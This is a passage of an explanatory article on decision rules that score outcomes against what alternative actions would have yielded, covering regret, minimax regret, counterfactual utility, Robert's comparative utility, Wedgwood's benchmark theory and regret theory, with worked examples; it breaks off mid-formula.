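# Decision rules for AI agents that compare each outcome with what other actions would have yielded

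## What it means to judge an action by its alternatives

Decision theory is the study of how an agent, such as a person, company or computer program, should choose when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. According to expected utility theory, the orthodox view, the agent should score each outcome an action might produce, weight each score by the outcome's probability, and take the action with the highest weighted average. An outcome's score does not depend on what other actions would have brought about.

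People often judge an outcome partly by what other actions would have yielded. A doctor may be far more troubled by a death that a drug caused than by one that no treatment could have prevented. An investor may be content with a 4 per cent return until she learns that the fund she turned down returned 20 per cent. Since the early 1950s, statisticians, economists and computer scientists have developed decision rules that include such comparisons. In recent years they have also argued about whether an agent that follows one of these rules can be coherent.

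### Actions, states and outcomes

Much of the vocabulary goes back to the American statistician Leonard Savage. An action is one of the options open to the agent, which takes exactly one of them, and the set of these options is the menu. A state is a full description of everything the agent is uncertain about. An action and a state together determine an outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), leaving the umbrella at home is an action, rain is a state, and the outcome is a miserable wet stroll. The division is useful because it separates the agent's beliefs about which state is the true one from its desires about outcomes.

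A small example has two equally likely states and three actions. The entries are utilities, which measure how much the agent wants each outcome.

| Action | State 1 | State 2 | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 3.5 |
| C | 0 | 7 | 3.5 |

An action's expected utility is the sum, over all states, of the state's probability times the action's utility in that state. For A this is ½ × 6 + ½ × 2 = 4. For B it is ½ × 3 + ½ × 4 = 3.5, and for C it is ½ × 0 + ½ × 7 = 3.5. An expected-utility agent therefore takes A and is indifferent between B and C. It calculates each row separately, so B would still score 3.5 if the rows for A and C were removed.

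An agent that judges an action by its alternatives also has to read the table down the columns, comparing the three actions in each state. In state 2, A is the worst of the three, so the action with the highest average is also the worst one half the time. B is never the best or the worst.

The numbers represent how the agent ranks gambles, not amounts of money or happiness. That 3 is halfway between 0 and 6 means the agent is indifferent between an outcome worth 3 for certain and a coin toss between outcomes worth 0 and 6. The zero point and the size of the unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit, but comparisons between differences don't depend on them. The drop from 6 to 3 equals the drop from 3 to 0 on any such scale. Regrets can be compared in the same way because regret is a difference, the utility of the best available action in a state minus the utility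 of the action taken. An agent that takes B in state 1 has a regret of 6 − 3 = 3.

### What the standard axioms forbid

The usual argument that an agent should maximise an average comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In 1944 they derived the rule from four conditions, or axioms, on preferences between lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each.

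Completeness requires that, of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them, which rules out having no view. Philosophers have doubts about this requirement. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, it is not obvious that a reasonable person must be able to rank two more people learning to read against two more people reaching the age of sixty. The doubt goes away if "prefers" only means "would choose", because the agent has to choose something.

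If an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, transitivity requires it to prefer X to Z, so its preferences cannot form a cycle. Suppose the agent instead prefers Z to X, and now holds X. It will pay a little to swap X for Z, again to swap Z for Y, and again to swap Y for X. It then holds what it started with but has less money. Decision theorists call such a series of trades a money pump.

Continuity requires that if an agent prefers X to Y and Y to Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good as Y. This rules out treating an outcome as so terrible that even a tiny chance of it is not worth taking for an ordinary gain. Many people say they would never risk their lives for ten dollars, but they would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, which carries a small risk of death.

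Independence is the least obvious of the four and the one people are best known for violating. If the agent prefers X to Y, it must also prefer a coin toss between X and Z to a coin toss between Y and Z. The part that two lotteries share must not affect how the agent ranks the parts that differ.

The French economist Maurice Allais devised a pair of choices in which many people judge an option by what the other would have yielded. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. In the first choice, one option pays $2,400 whatever the ticket. The other pays $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100, and nothing on ticket 1. Many people take the sure $2,400. In the second choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay nothing under either option. This leaves $2,400 on tickets 1 to 34 against $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and many of the same people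 switch to the $2,500 option. Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, so the independence axiom implies they should make no difference. The reason people commonly give is that walking away with nothing is worse when they could have had $2,400 for certain.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies all four axioms exactly when some utility function's expected value ranks lotteries as the agent does. This means anyone who rejects a component of expected utility theory must also reject at least one axiom, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) points out. Critics of agents that weigh alternatives therefore look for the axiom that such agents break.

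### Standard and counterfactual utility

Y(A) denotes the outcome that action A would produce, Y(B) the outcome that B would produce, and so on. A standard utility for taking B has the form u(B; Y(B)), so it depends only on the action taken and its outcome. The action is listed separately because it can have drawbacks apart from that outcome, such as a drug's price and side effects. A counterfactual utility for taking B has the form u(B; Y(A), Y(B), Y(C)), so it can also depend on the outcomes of the actions the agent did not take. *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility* (Koch, Imai and Strzalecki, 2026) gives these definitions. Under both, the agent maximises expected utility. A standard utility is a counterfactual utility that does not vary with the outcomes of the other actions.

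Suppose an agent scores each outcome as its ordinary utility minus half the regret. Taking B in state 1 has a standard score of 3. A would have yielded 6, so the regret is 3 and the counterfactual score is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5. If A were unavailable, B would be the best action in state 1 and its counterfactual score would also be 3.

A counterfactual score also requires more information than a standard one. Suppose C's two entries trade places, so that C yields 7 in state 1 and 0 in state 2. C is still an even chance of 7 or 0, with an expected utility of 3.5, so a standard agent has no reason to care about the change. But the swap changes how A compares with C. In the original table, A does better than C by 6 in state 1 and worse by 5 in state 2. After the swap, A does worse by 1 in state 1 and better by 2 in state 2. The swap changes the joint distribution, meaning the probabilities of every combination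 of outcomes across all the actions, even though it leaves the separate probabilities for each action, called the marginal distributions, unchanged.

### Four kinds of patient

Statisticians usually discuss this with medical examples, in a framework that Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin developed. Each patient has two potential outcomes, one with the drug and one without it. If the only outcomes are survival and death, there are four kinds of patient. Koch and Imai (2026), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, call them always survivors, responders (who live only with the drug), harmed (who live only without it) and never survivors. A patient's kind corresponds to the state in the earlier table, because the doctor does not know it and it determines the outcome of every action.

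Here are two invented populations of 100 patients each.

| Kind of patient | With the drug | Without the drug | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always survivors | live | live | 50 | 20 |
| Responders | live | die | 10 | 40 |
| Harmed | die | live | 0 | 30 |
| Never survivors | die | die | 40 | 10 |

In both populations, 60 patients survive if everyone gets the drug and 50 survive if nobody does, so a doctor who counts only survivors would give the drug in both. But in population 1 the drug saves 10 people and kills no one, while in population 2 it saves 40 and kills 30 who would have lived without it.

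Now suppose the doctor follows the principle of doing no harm. She scores the drug +1 for each life it saves and −2 for each death it causes. Withholding it scores zero. The drug scores +10 in population 1, but 40 − 60 = −20 in population 2, so she withholds it there. If she had weighted lives saved and deaths caused equally, the drug would have scored +10 in both populations, which is the difference in survivors. The joint distribution affects her decision only because she gives more weight to deaths caused than to lives saved. In population 2, she withholds the drug once a death caused counts for more than four thirds of a life saved.

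Averages can hide this sort of difference between real groups as well as invented ones. Koch and Imai cite an example from Mueller and Pearl in which a treatment has the same average effect on survival for men and women but is safe for the women and harmful to some of the men.

A doctor cannot observe a patient's kind, because the patient either gets the drug or does not, and the other outcome stays hidden. In both populations, even a perfect randomised trial, which gives the drug to half the patients by lot, would show 60 per cent survival in one group and 50 per cent in the other, so it could not distinguish the two populations. Critics of counterfactual utilities have made this one of their main objections.

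### Why anyone would want such an agent

Avoiding harm is the clearest motive. Koch and Imai also discuss a judge who must decide whether to release an arrestee before trial, release the person under supervision, or detain them. A standard utility can count detention as a loss, but it cannot make that loss larger for someone who would have committed no crime if released, because that depends on the outcome of an action the judge did not take. Many people would say that detention wrongs this person most.

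Another motive for these rules is regret. If people dislike learning that they could have done better, an agent that chooses on their behalf has some reason to take that dislike into account, though how strong a reason is open to dispute. The fact that people try to avoid regret when they choose does not show that they should, and one could equally regard the feeling as a mistake that a well-designed agent should not copy.

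The remaining motive, which is unrelated to feelings, is that the agent sometimes has no probabilities for the states and so cannot compute an expected utility. *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions* (2026) recounts that the statistician Abraham Wald responded to this problem by looking for a rule that gives satisfactory results whatever the true state is. One way to make this precise is to keep the largest possible regret as small as possible, which is known as minimax regret. According to *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019), a rule with small maximum regret is close to the best available in every state. This guarantee is attractive for an agent that may face conditions its designer did not foresee.

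### From Savage's review to the present dispute

In *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), Wald treated statistics as a game against nature and proposed choosing the rule whose worst result is least bad. Savage reviewed the book in the *Journal of the American Statistical Association* in 1951. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) describes how his review distinguished two measures of a bad result. The first is how little the agent earns, and the second is how much less it earns than the best action would have earned in the same state. An agent that takes A in state 2 earns 2, which is a modest gain on the first measure but a shortfall of 5 on the second, since C would have earned 7. The two measures agree only when the best action in every state earns zero. Savage thought that minimising the worst result on the first measure was ultra-pessimistic, and that in some problems no amount of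 data would change the agent's choice under that rule.

Savage called his measure "loss". According to Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, the name "regret" seems to come from John Milnor in 1951, and Savage disliked it as "charged with emotion". Savage also claimed little originality for the idea, although Wald had regarded it as different from his own. Savage did not stay committed to the rule he had built on it, and in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972) he listed minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of contemporary statistics.

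In 1982, David Bell and, separately, Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden reintroduced the emotion of regret with regret theory, which adds anticipated regret and its opposite, rejoicing, to the utility of an outcome to explain choices like those in Allais's example. Unlike Savage, who was concerned with missing probabilities, Bell, Loomes and Sugden assumed the probabilities were available.

Recent work on counterfactual utilities started in causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect, and grew quickly in the 2020s. Its typical examples involve patients and arrestees. The work has met strong resistance. Gelman and Mikhaeil argued in 2025 that such utilities violate the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms and can lead to money pumps, and Sawant and Stensrud argued in 2026 that they can violate transitivity. Koch and colleagues reply that the axioms hold if one describes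 each prospect by what every action would have yielded, not only by what the agent receives.

### The designer's tasks

Anyone building or judging an agent of this kind has to make a series of decisions, most of which depend on earlier ones.

The designer must first choose the comparator, which is what the agent measures an outcome against. In state 1, B's 3 looks poor beside A's 6 and good beside C's 0. The comparator could also be the result of a default action, such as doing nothing, which is the usual choice when the aim is to avoid harm. The designer must then decide whether a shortfall of 6 counts twice as much as a shortfall of 3 or more than twice as much, and whether gains over the comparator can make up for losses. Without probabilities, the designer also needs a way to combine results across states that does not rely on an average.

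After choosing a score, the designer has to find out what the other actions would have yielded, or else switch to a score that the available data can support. The designer then tests the rule for coherence by checking whether the agent's preferences are circular, whether adding an action it would never take changes its choice between two others, and which axioms the rule satisfies. Finally, an agent that acts more than once may make a plan and no longer want to carry it out when the later steps arrive, so the designer has to check the rule over whole sequences of choices as well as single ones.

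## Choosing what to compare with

An agent that judges actions by their alternatives can use several comparisons. The most common is with the best action in each state, which gives regret. The agent can also compare an action with each of the others in turn. In state 1 of the three-action table, A yields 6, B yields 3 and C yields 0, so B is 3 worse than A and 3 better than C.

The agent could also compare each action's outcome with the best outcome among the other actions. In state 1, B and C are still compared with A's 6, but A is compared with B's 3, so A scores +3 even though its regret is zero. Other options are the average of all the actions' outcomes, which is 3 in state 1, and the result of a default action.

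One would expect these comparators to lead to different choices, but in many cases they all lead to the same one.

### Why minimising expected regret changes nothing

Let u(x, s) be the utility of action x in state s, and p(s) the probability of s. Suppose the agent subtracts from every utility a comparator k(s) that depends only on the state, and then averages the differences:

Σ p(s) × [u(x, s) − k(s)] = Σ p(s) × u(x, s) − Σ p(s) × k(s)

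The first sum on the right is the expected utility of x. The second does not involve x, so it is the same for every action and cannot affect how the agent ranks them.

If k(s) is the utility of the best action in s, the result is regret with its sign reversed, because regret counts a shortfall as positive. In the three-action table, the best action yields 6 in state 1 and 7 in state 2, an average of 6.5.

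| Action | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 | Expected regret | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3.5 |
| C | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3.5 |

In every row, expected regret is 6.5 minus expected utility, so an agent that minimises expected regret takes A and is indifferent between B and C, like an expected-utility agent. The same is true if the comparator is the menu average, the worst action in each state or a default.

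Comparing an action with each rival in turn doesn't change the ranking either, because the average difference between actions A and B is A's expected utility minus B's. David Robert (2025), in *The Principles of Rational Choice*, describes a theory of this kind by the philosopher Mark Colyvan, which differs from expected utility only in some problems with infinitely many states. In the St Petersburg game, a coin is tossed until it lands heads, and the prize doubles with every toss. Suppose a second game pays one unit more on every sequence of tosses. Both games have an infinite expected prize, so expected utility cannot rank them, but an agent that averages the differences ranks the second game higher because the difference is 1 in every state.

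This equivalence also means that an agent minimising expected regret does not need the joint distribution of outcomes. If C's two entries are swapped, the expected regrets fall to 1.5, 2 and 2, but A still ranks first. Adding an action to the menu may raise the comparator, but this raises every existing action's expected regret by the same amount, so their ranking stays the same. An agent told to minimise expected regret is therefore an ordinary expected-utility agent, even if its designer hoped the rule would make it more cautious.

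### Four ways a comparison can matter

The proof assumes that the agent uses each difference itself as the score, averages the scores, and uses the same comparator and the same probabilities for every action. The comparison can change the agent's choice if any of these four conditions fails, but not otherwise.

The doctor who counted a death caused as twice a life saved weighted differences non-linearly. An agent that looks only at its worst case does not average. In the table, B's largest regret is 3, against 5 for A and 6 for C, so an agent that minimises its largest regret chooses B.

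The other two departures affect the second sum in the proof, Σ p(s) × k(s). This sum is no longer the same for every action, and so does not cancel, if the comparator varies with the action, or if the comparator is fixed but the probabilities of the states depend on which action the agent takes. Philosophers have proposed a decision theory based on each departure.

### Comparing an action with the best of the others

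Robert's expected comparative utility theory compares each action with the best of the other actions in each state. For each state, the agent subtracts the highest utility that any other action yields from the utility of the action being evaluated. It then averages these differences across states, weighted by the states' probabilities, and chooses the action with the highest average.

Suppose there are two equally likely states and three actions. Action a yields 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, b yields 0 in the first and 9 in the second, and c yields 6 in both.

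| Action | State 1 | State 2 | Best of the others in each state | Expected utility | Average comparator | Expected comparative utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | 6, 9 | 5 | 7.5 | −2.5 |
| b | 0 | 9 | 10, 6 | 4.5 | 8 | −3.5 |
| c | 6 | 6 | 10, 9 | 6 | 9.5 | −3.5 |

An expected-utility agent takes c, but Robert's agent takes a. The column of average comparators shows why. In state 1 the best action is a, so the agent measures b and c against a's 10 but measures a only against c's 6. In state 2, b gets the same advantage. The agent always measures c against the best action, because c is never the best action itself.

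If b is removed, a's comparator is c's 6 in both states, and c's comparator is a's 10 and 0. Then a scores −1 and c scores +1, so the agent takes c. Removing b therefore changes the agent's preference from a to c, even though it doesn't take b in either case.

With only two actions, each is the other's comparator, so an action's score is its expected utility minus the other's. Robert's agent therefore always agrees with an expected-utility agent. The two agents can choose differently only when there are at least three actions and some uncertainty about the state.

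When they do, Robert's agent tends to avoid compromises. In one of Robert's examples, Alice is about to take a walk, with an even chance of sun or rain, and has five choices of rain gear. Full rain gear is worth 2 in sun and 10 in rain, no rain gear is worth 10 and 2, and three choices in between are worth 4 and 8, 6 and 6, and 8 and 4. All five have an expected utility of 6. But the two extremes score −3 on Robert's measure and the three compromises score −4, so by that measure Alice should dress fully for one kind of weather. If the first compromise improves from 4 and 8 to 5 and 8, its expected utility rises to 6.5, the highest of the five, but its score of −3.5 is still lower than the extremes' −3. Robert admits that ruling out compromises may seem counterintuitive.

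In his latest version, the agent also subtracts from each action's average the highest average among the other actions. In the three-action example, this changes a's score from −2.5 to +1 and the other two scores to −1. The ranking stays the same. Robert adds this step because he thinks an action worth choosing should not have a negative score, and without the step every action on a menu can score below zero.

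### Robert's argument for the theory

Robert argues that an agent should choose the most "choiceworthy" action rather than be guided by its preferences, and that how choiceworthy an action is depends on what the agent would give up by taking it. He does not dispute that a rational agent's preferences follow expected utility.

Robert begins with choices that involve no uncertainty. Suppose action *a* yields 100 in two situations, while its two alternatives yield −100 each in the first and 99 each in the second. The agent should take *a* both times. Taking an alternative would yield 200 less in the first situation but only 1 less in the second, so Robert concludes that *a* is more choiceworthy where the alternatives are worse. Regret does not reflect this difference, because the best action has zero regret however far ahead it is. Robert calls this a double standard, since an inferior action's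 regret does depend on how far behind it is. An action that the agent must take also has the same regret as one that merely ties for best.

Robert extends the measure to uncertain choices by borrowing a principle from Ralph Wedgwood's *Gandalf's solution to the Newcomb problem* (2013). The principle is that the agent should compare the available actions within each state as if it knew that state was the true one, and ignore how pleasant the state is to be in. Averaging the measure over the states then gives expected comparative utility.

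This argument has gaps. When there is no uncertainty, the action with the highest utility always has the highest comparative utility, so Robert's measure never changes the choice. One can accept all his claims about those cases, taking the measure to show how much it matters to choose well, without agreeing that an uncertain agent should average it. Wedgwood's principle does not settle this either. As Wedgwood observed in an early draft of his paper, standard theory already respects the principle when the probabilities do not depend on the choice. In that case, adding 100 to the utility of every action in one state does not change the expected-utility ranking.

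The comparator also doesn't correspond to anything the agent gives up. In the three-action example, a's comparator is c's 6 in state 1 and b's 9 in state 2, an average of 7.5. If the agent passes up a, it has to choose b or c without knowing the state, so the most it can get on average is 6, from c.

Robert also argues that over many independent repetitions of the same choice, an agent that follows his rule will almost certainly accumulate more comparative utility than one that follows a different rule. He conjectures that in such long series his rule and expected utility always lead to the same choices. The three-action example disproves this. Over 1,000 independent repetitions, Robert's agent takes a every time and ends up with about 5,000 units of utility, while an agent that takes c ends up with 6,000. Robert's agent gets more comparative utility, at about −2,500 against −3,500, but it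 is hard to see why anyone would want that if it means getting about 1,000 fewer units of what they actually value.

### The problem of the second dagger

The philosopher Paul Bartha described the reversal to Robert in a story. An assassin must choose between poison and a dagger, and the target may be in any of three places with equal probability. The poison is worth 12, 6 and 6 in the three places, and the dagger 3, 12 and 12. The dagger scores higher on both expected utility (9 to 8) and Robert's measure (+1 to −1). The assassin then notices a slightly larger dagger, worth 3, 11 and 12. The poison still scores −1 on Robert's measure, but the first dagger drops to about −2.7 because the larger one does almost as well in the second place and equally well in the third. The larger dagger scores about −3.3, so the measure now tells the assassin to switch to the poison.

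Robert considered an earlier version of this objection, in which the agent presses a green or a red button and can press the red one with either hand. He replied that a menu should list every complete combination of things the agent could do at that moment. If the red button is listed once for each hand, the green one should be too, and with four entries the original ranking returns. This reply doesn't apply to Bartha's story, because the assassin really has three weapons.

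Robert concedes that switching to the poison is counterintuitive. He answers that anyone who finds it absurd is considering which weapon the assassin should prefer, when they should be considering which one is choiceworthy. His defence therefore depends entirely on the argument for choiceworthiness, which has the gaps described above.

Adding a clearly inferior action can reverse the agent's choice. In an example that Robert credits to an anonymous reviewer, state 1 has a probability of 0.001 and state 2 a probability of 0.999. Action A yields 1,000 in state 1 and 1 in state 2, while action B yields 0 and 2. Robert's agent narrowly chooses A. Adding action C, which yields 900 and 0 and is therefore worse than A in both states, makes the agent switch to B. Anyone who can add actions to the menu could manipulate an agent in this way.

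Robert's remedy is to have the agent ignore outcomes with probabilities very close to zero. This might deal with the reviewer's example, if the cut-off is above 0.001. It doesn't help with the second dagger, where each place has a probability of one third, or with the example of a, b and c, where each state has a probability of one half. In that example, listing a twice would remove a's lead in state 1 and lower its score to −4.5, so the agent would take b or c instead. A designer who used this rule would have to decide what counts as a separate action before the agent could choose.

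### Newcomb's problem

A comparator that depends only on the state can also affect the choice if the states' probabilities vary with the action. The best-known example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick presented in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A highly reliable predictor has already guessed what the agent will do, and put the million in the opaque box only if it expected the agent to take that box alone.

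| Action | Million in the box | Box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The agent's choice is strong evidence of whether the box is full, although it does not affect the contents. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should use this evidence. An agent that follows evidential decision theory weights each outcome by the probability of the state given the action. If the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has one of $11,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory uses the same probabilities for both actions because it cannot affect which state it is in. Taking both boxes then has an expected value $1,000 higher than taking one, whatever those probabilities are.

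Wedgwood thinks the causal answer is right here, because it is foolish to give up money one could have taken. But he thinks causal decision theory gives the wrong answer in a case from the philosopher Andy Egan. The agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Pressing is worth 10 if the agent is not a psychopath and −90 if it is, because it would die too. Not pressing is worth zero. The agent is almost certain that only a psychopath would press the button. Under causal decision theory, an agent that puts its chance of being a psychopath at less than 10 per cent should press, even though pressing would convince it that it was about to die.

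### Measuring against the average in each state

Wedgwood's benchmark theory combines the evidential theory's probabilities with a comparison inside each state. The agent takes the action x that maximises

Σ p(s | x) × [u(x, s) − k(s)]

where p(s | x) is the probability of state s given that the agent takes x, and the benchmark k(s) is the average utility of the available actions in s.

Comparing each outcome with the average gives the answer Wedgwood wants in both Newcomb's problem and the button case. In Newcomb's problem, the average is $1,000,500 if the million is there and $500 if it is not. In either state, taking both boxes yields $500 more than the average and taking one yields $500 less, so the agent takes both whatever the probabilities. In the button case, pressing scores −45 if the agent is a psychopath and +5 if it isn't, while not pressing scores +45 and −5. An agent that presses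 is almost certainly a psychopath, so pressing scores about −45. An agent that doesn't press almost certainly isn't one, so not pressing scores about −5. That is the higher score, so the agent doesn't press.

The name of the principle behind the theory comes from *The Lord of the Rings*. Frodo wishes that these events had not happened in his time, and Gandalf replies that all they can decide is what to do with the time they have. Wedgwood interprets the "time" as the state. An evidential agent that takes one box is comparing a million dollars in one state with a thousand in another. Wedgwood thinks it should not make that comparison, because it cannot choose between the states.

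He uses an average as the benchmark because comparing with the best action ignores how far that action beats the others. Robert quotes his example of an agent choosing between two actions. If it takes A, A will turn out slightly better than B, and if it takes B, B will turn out far better than A. Regret is zero both times, so an agent that minimises regret is indifferent, although B seems the better choice. With an average as the benchmark, B scores higher because its lead is larger.

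An agent that follows the theory can end up with less money than one that doesn't. In Wedgwood's draft, a predictor fills two boxes and the agent may take one. If the predictor expected the agent to go left, there is $100 in the left box and $120 in the right. If it expected the agent to go right, there is $1,000 in the left box and $500 in the right. An agent is nearly certain to get $100 by going left and $500 by going right. But $100 is only $10 below the average of the two boxes when the predictor expected left, while $500 is $250 below the average when it expected right, so the benchmark agent goes left. Wedgwood finds this acceptable, though he reports that many of the philosophers he asked did not.

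### Objections to the average

The average depends on which actions are available, and here changing it does not affect every action's score equally. Suppose the agent facing Newcomb's problem may also take neither box. The average falls to $667,000 if the million is there and to about $333 if it is not. With a predictor that is right 99 per cent of the time, taking one box now scores about +$330,000 and taking both scores about +$4,000. Adding the option to take neither box therefore changes the theory's answer from two boxes to one in the problem it was built to solve.

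Wedgwood noticed this kind of difficulty in his draft. Nearly every real choice includes terrible options, such as committing a crime that is certain to end in arrest. If there are enough of them, and they are about equally bad in every state, the average value of the options hardly differs across states. Subtracting that average then makes almost no difference, so the rule is nearly the same as evidential decision theory.

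The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz discusses Wedgwood's replies in *Some counterexamples to the Benchmark Theory*. One reply is that a new option may sometimes reasonably change how an agent ranks the old ones. Schwarz agrees, but objects that under this theory it also does so in cases where it clearly should not. Wedgwood's other reply is to leave "insane" options out of the average. An option counts as insane if the agent is certain it won't take it, or if another action dominates it, meaning that the other action does better in every state. Schwarz answers that we can suppose the agent is not certain. Excluding dominated actions rules out walking away with neither box, but it also rules out taking one box, because taking both always pays $1,000 more. That leaves only one option in Newcomb's problem.

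Rachael Briggs raised a further difficulty in 2010, which Schwarz describes using the button case. Suppose there is a third action worth −210 if the agent is a psychopath and −10 if it is not. With this action in the average, pressing the button scores +10 and not pressing scores 0, so the agent presses. Not pressing dominates the new action, so Wedgwood could exclude that action from the average. But suppose there is also a very improbable state in which the new action is the best of the three. Then nothing dominates it, so it goes back into the average and the agent presses again. It seems absurd that such a remote possibility should decide whether the agent presses a button that will almost certainly kill it.

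Schwarz adds a case in which every action looks like a serious option. The agent can press a red button, a green button or neither. It is confident that its twin, who faces the same choice, will do whatever it does.

| Agent's action | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $10 | $0 | $10 |
| Green | $5 | $5 | −$40 |
| Neither | $0 | $10 | $0 |

No action dominates another. Pressing red almost certainly yields $10 and pressing neither almost certainly yields nothing, and Schwarz notes that both evidential decision theory and sensible forms of causal decision theory favour red. But when the twin presses neither, green's −$40 lowers the average to −$10. Pressing neither scores +10, against +5 for red and 0 for green, so the benchmark agent presses neither and gets nothing. If green were unavailable, it would press red.

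Even with just two actions, the theory can give odd results. Suppose killing all psychopaths is worth 100 instead of 10 to an agent that is not a psychopath. Not pressing the button then scores −50, while pressing still scores −45. Under the theory, the agent should now press, although it is as certain as before that pressing will kill it.

These objections apply to the average, and one can reject the average while keeping the principle that led Wedgwood to it. Bassett (2015) criticizes the theory in *A critique of benchmark theory*, but accepts that it picks out intuitively rational actions in a number of cases. Bassett also calls Gandalf's principle "eminently sensible", in a passage that Robert quotes.

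### Comparing actions in pairs

A decision rule can keep other actions out of a comparison by considering only two at a time. *Tournament decision theory* (Podgorski, 2022) treats each choice as a tournament in which the options compete in pairs. Podgorski traces the problems of causal decision theory to what he calls decision-dependence, where something the agent uses to evaluate its options can change with its decision. In the button case, how good pressing looks depends on how likely the agent is to be a psychopath, and that depends on whether it presses.

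Wedgwood's rule for two actions illustrates the effect of comparing actions in pairs. In Schwarz's table, "red" beats "neither" and ties with "green", while "neither" beats "green". "Red" is therefore the only action that no other action beats, and the −$40 for "green" doesn't affect the comparison between "red" and "neither".

But pairing has its own difficulty, as another of Schwarz's examples shows. The agent and its twin again choose between red, green and neither, with these payoffs.

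| Agent's action | Twin presses red | Twin presses green | Twin presses neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $5 | $30 | $200 |
| Green | $55 | $0 | $40 |
| Neither | $60 | $60 | $60 |

If the benchmark is the average of all three actions, the agent presses green, even though pressing neither pays more whatever the twin does. If the agent compares the actions in pairs, pressing neither does beat green. But green beats red, because an agent that presses green ends up $30 worse off than if it had pressed red, while one that presses red ends up $50 worse off than if it had pressed green. Red beats pressing neither, because red's shortfall is $55 and the shortfall from pressing neither is $140. Each action therefore beats one rival and loses to the other, so the agent still needs a rule for choosing a winner.

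## Weighing regret when probabilities are known

An agent that compares two actions in each state and averages the differences in utility, weighted by probability, ranks the actions as expected utility does. In regret theory, the agent passes each difference through a function, usually written Q, before weighting it by probability and adding up the results. Q can give large differences disproportionate weight.

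### The procedure for two actions

To compare actions A and B, the agent subtracts B's utility from A's in each state, applies Q to the difference, multiplies by the state's probability and adds the results. It prefers A if the total is positive:

Σ p(s) × Q(u(A, s) − u(B, s)) > 0

Q must be increasing, so that a bigger advantage counts for more. It must also be odd, meaning Q(−d) = −Q(d). An advantage of 5 for A then counts in A's favour as much as it counts against B, and the answer doesn't depend on which action the agent lists first.

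If Q is a straight line, the rule is the same as expected utility. If Q is convex for gains, it gets steeper as the difference grows, so a difference of 8 counts for more than eight times as much as a difference of 1. Economists call an agent with such a Q regret-averse.

Suppose action A is better than action B by 1 with probability 0.9 and worse by 8 with probability 0.1. The average difference is 0.9 − 0.8 = +0.1, so an expected-utility agent takes A. If Q, the function that weighs each difference, squares it and keeps its sign, the average becomes 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 64 = −5.5, so a regret-averse agent takes B.

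Regret aversion can also lead an agent to take risks. Suppose a lottery ticket leaves its buyer better off by 8 one time in ten and worse off by 1 otherwise. The average change is −0.1, but the same Q gives +5.5, so the regret-averse agent buys the ticket to avoid the large regret of missing the prize.

Regret aversion is also different from avoiding harm. If the only outcomes are survival and death, every non-zero difference has the same size, so the shape of Q cannot matter. A regret-averse doctor would give the drug in both populations of 100 patients described earlier, because an odd Q gives equal weight to a life saved and a death caused.

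### Three versions of the theory

Loomes and Sugden started from feelings in their 1982 paper. They gave each outcome x a "choiceless utility" c(x), which is what it would be worth to someone who had simply received it without choosing. Someone who chooses x and misses y then gets

c(x) + R(c(x) − c(y))

where R is negative for regret and positive for rejoicing. The agent takes the action with the higher expected total. Subtracting one action's total from the other's gives Q(d) = d + R(d) − R(−d), where d is the difference in choiceless utility. This Q is odd whatever the shape of R.

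Bell's version, also from 1982, has the same structure but a different interpretation of u. *A Quantitative Measurement of Regret Theory* (Bleichrodt, Cillo and Diecidue, 2010) explains that Bell took u to measure strength of preference. In both versions, a person would have to rely on introspection to report u.

The mathematician Peter Fishburn proposed a more general form, also in 1982. He replaced Q and u with a single function ψ(x, y) that gives the net advantage of getting x over getting y. ψ must be skew-symmetric, meaning that ψ(x, y) = −ψ(y, x), but it need not depend on a difference in utility. Fishburn's agent compares lotteries, which are probability distributions over outcomes, rather than actions in states. It pairs every outcome of one lottery with every outcome of the other and weights ψ for each pair by the product of their probabilities, as if the lotteries were independent,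 so it needs only the marginal distributions.

Loomes and Sugden used the same kind of function in 1987 but kept the states. In their general form, an agent is regret-averse if one large gap counts for more than the two smaller gaps that make it up, that is, if ψ(x, z) is greater than ψ(x, y) + ψ(y, z) whenever x is better than y and y is better than z.

### Two choices that contradict expected utility

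Regret theory's best-known success is in explaining choices like those Allais devised. Koch and colleagues use a pair that the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky put to experimental subjects in 1979. The first choice was between an 80 per cent chance of $4,000 and $3,000 for certain, and most people took the $3,000. The second was between a 20 per cent chance of $4,000 and a 25 per cent chance of $3,000, and most people took the chance of $4,000.

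No expected-utility agent can make both choices. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first choice implies that u(3,000) is greater than 0.8 × u(4,000). The second implies that 0.2 × u(4,000) is greater than 0.25 × u(3,000). Dividing both sides by 0.25 shows that 0.8 × u(4,000) is greater than u(3,000), which contradicts the first inequality.

Koch and colleagues show how to get this pattern from a utility that they credit to Bell. The agent scores a payoff of y as

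y + 1 − exp(−λr)

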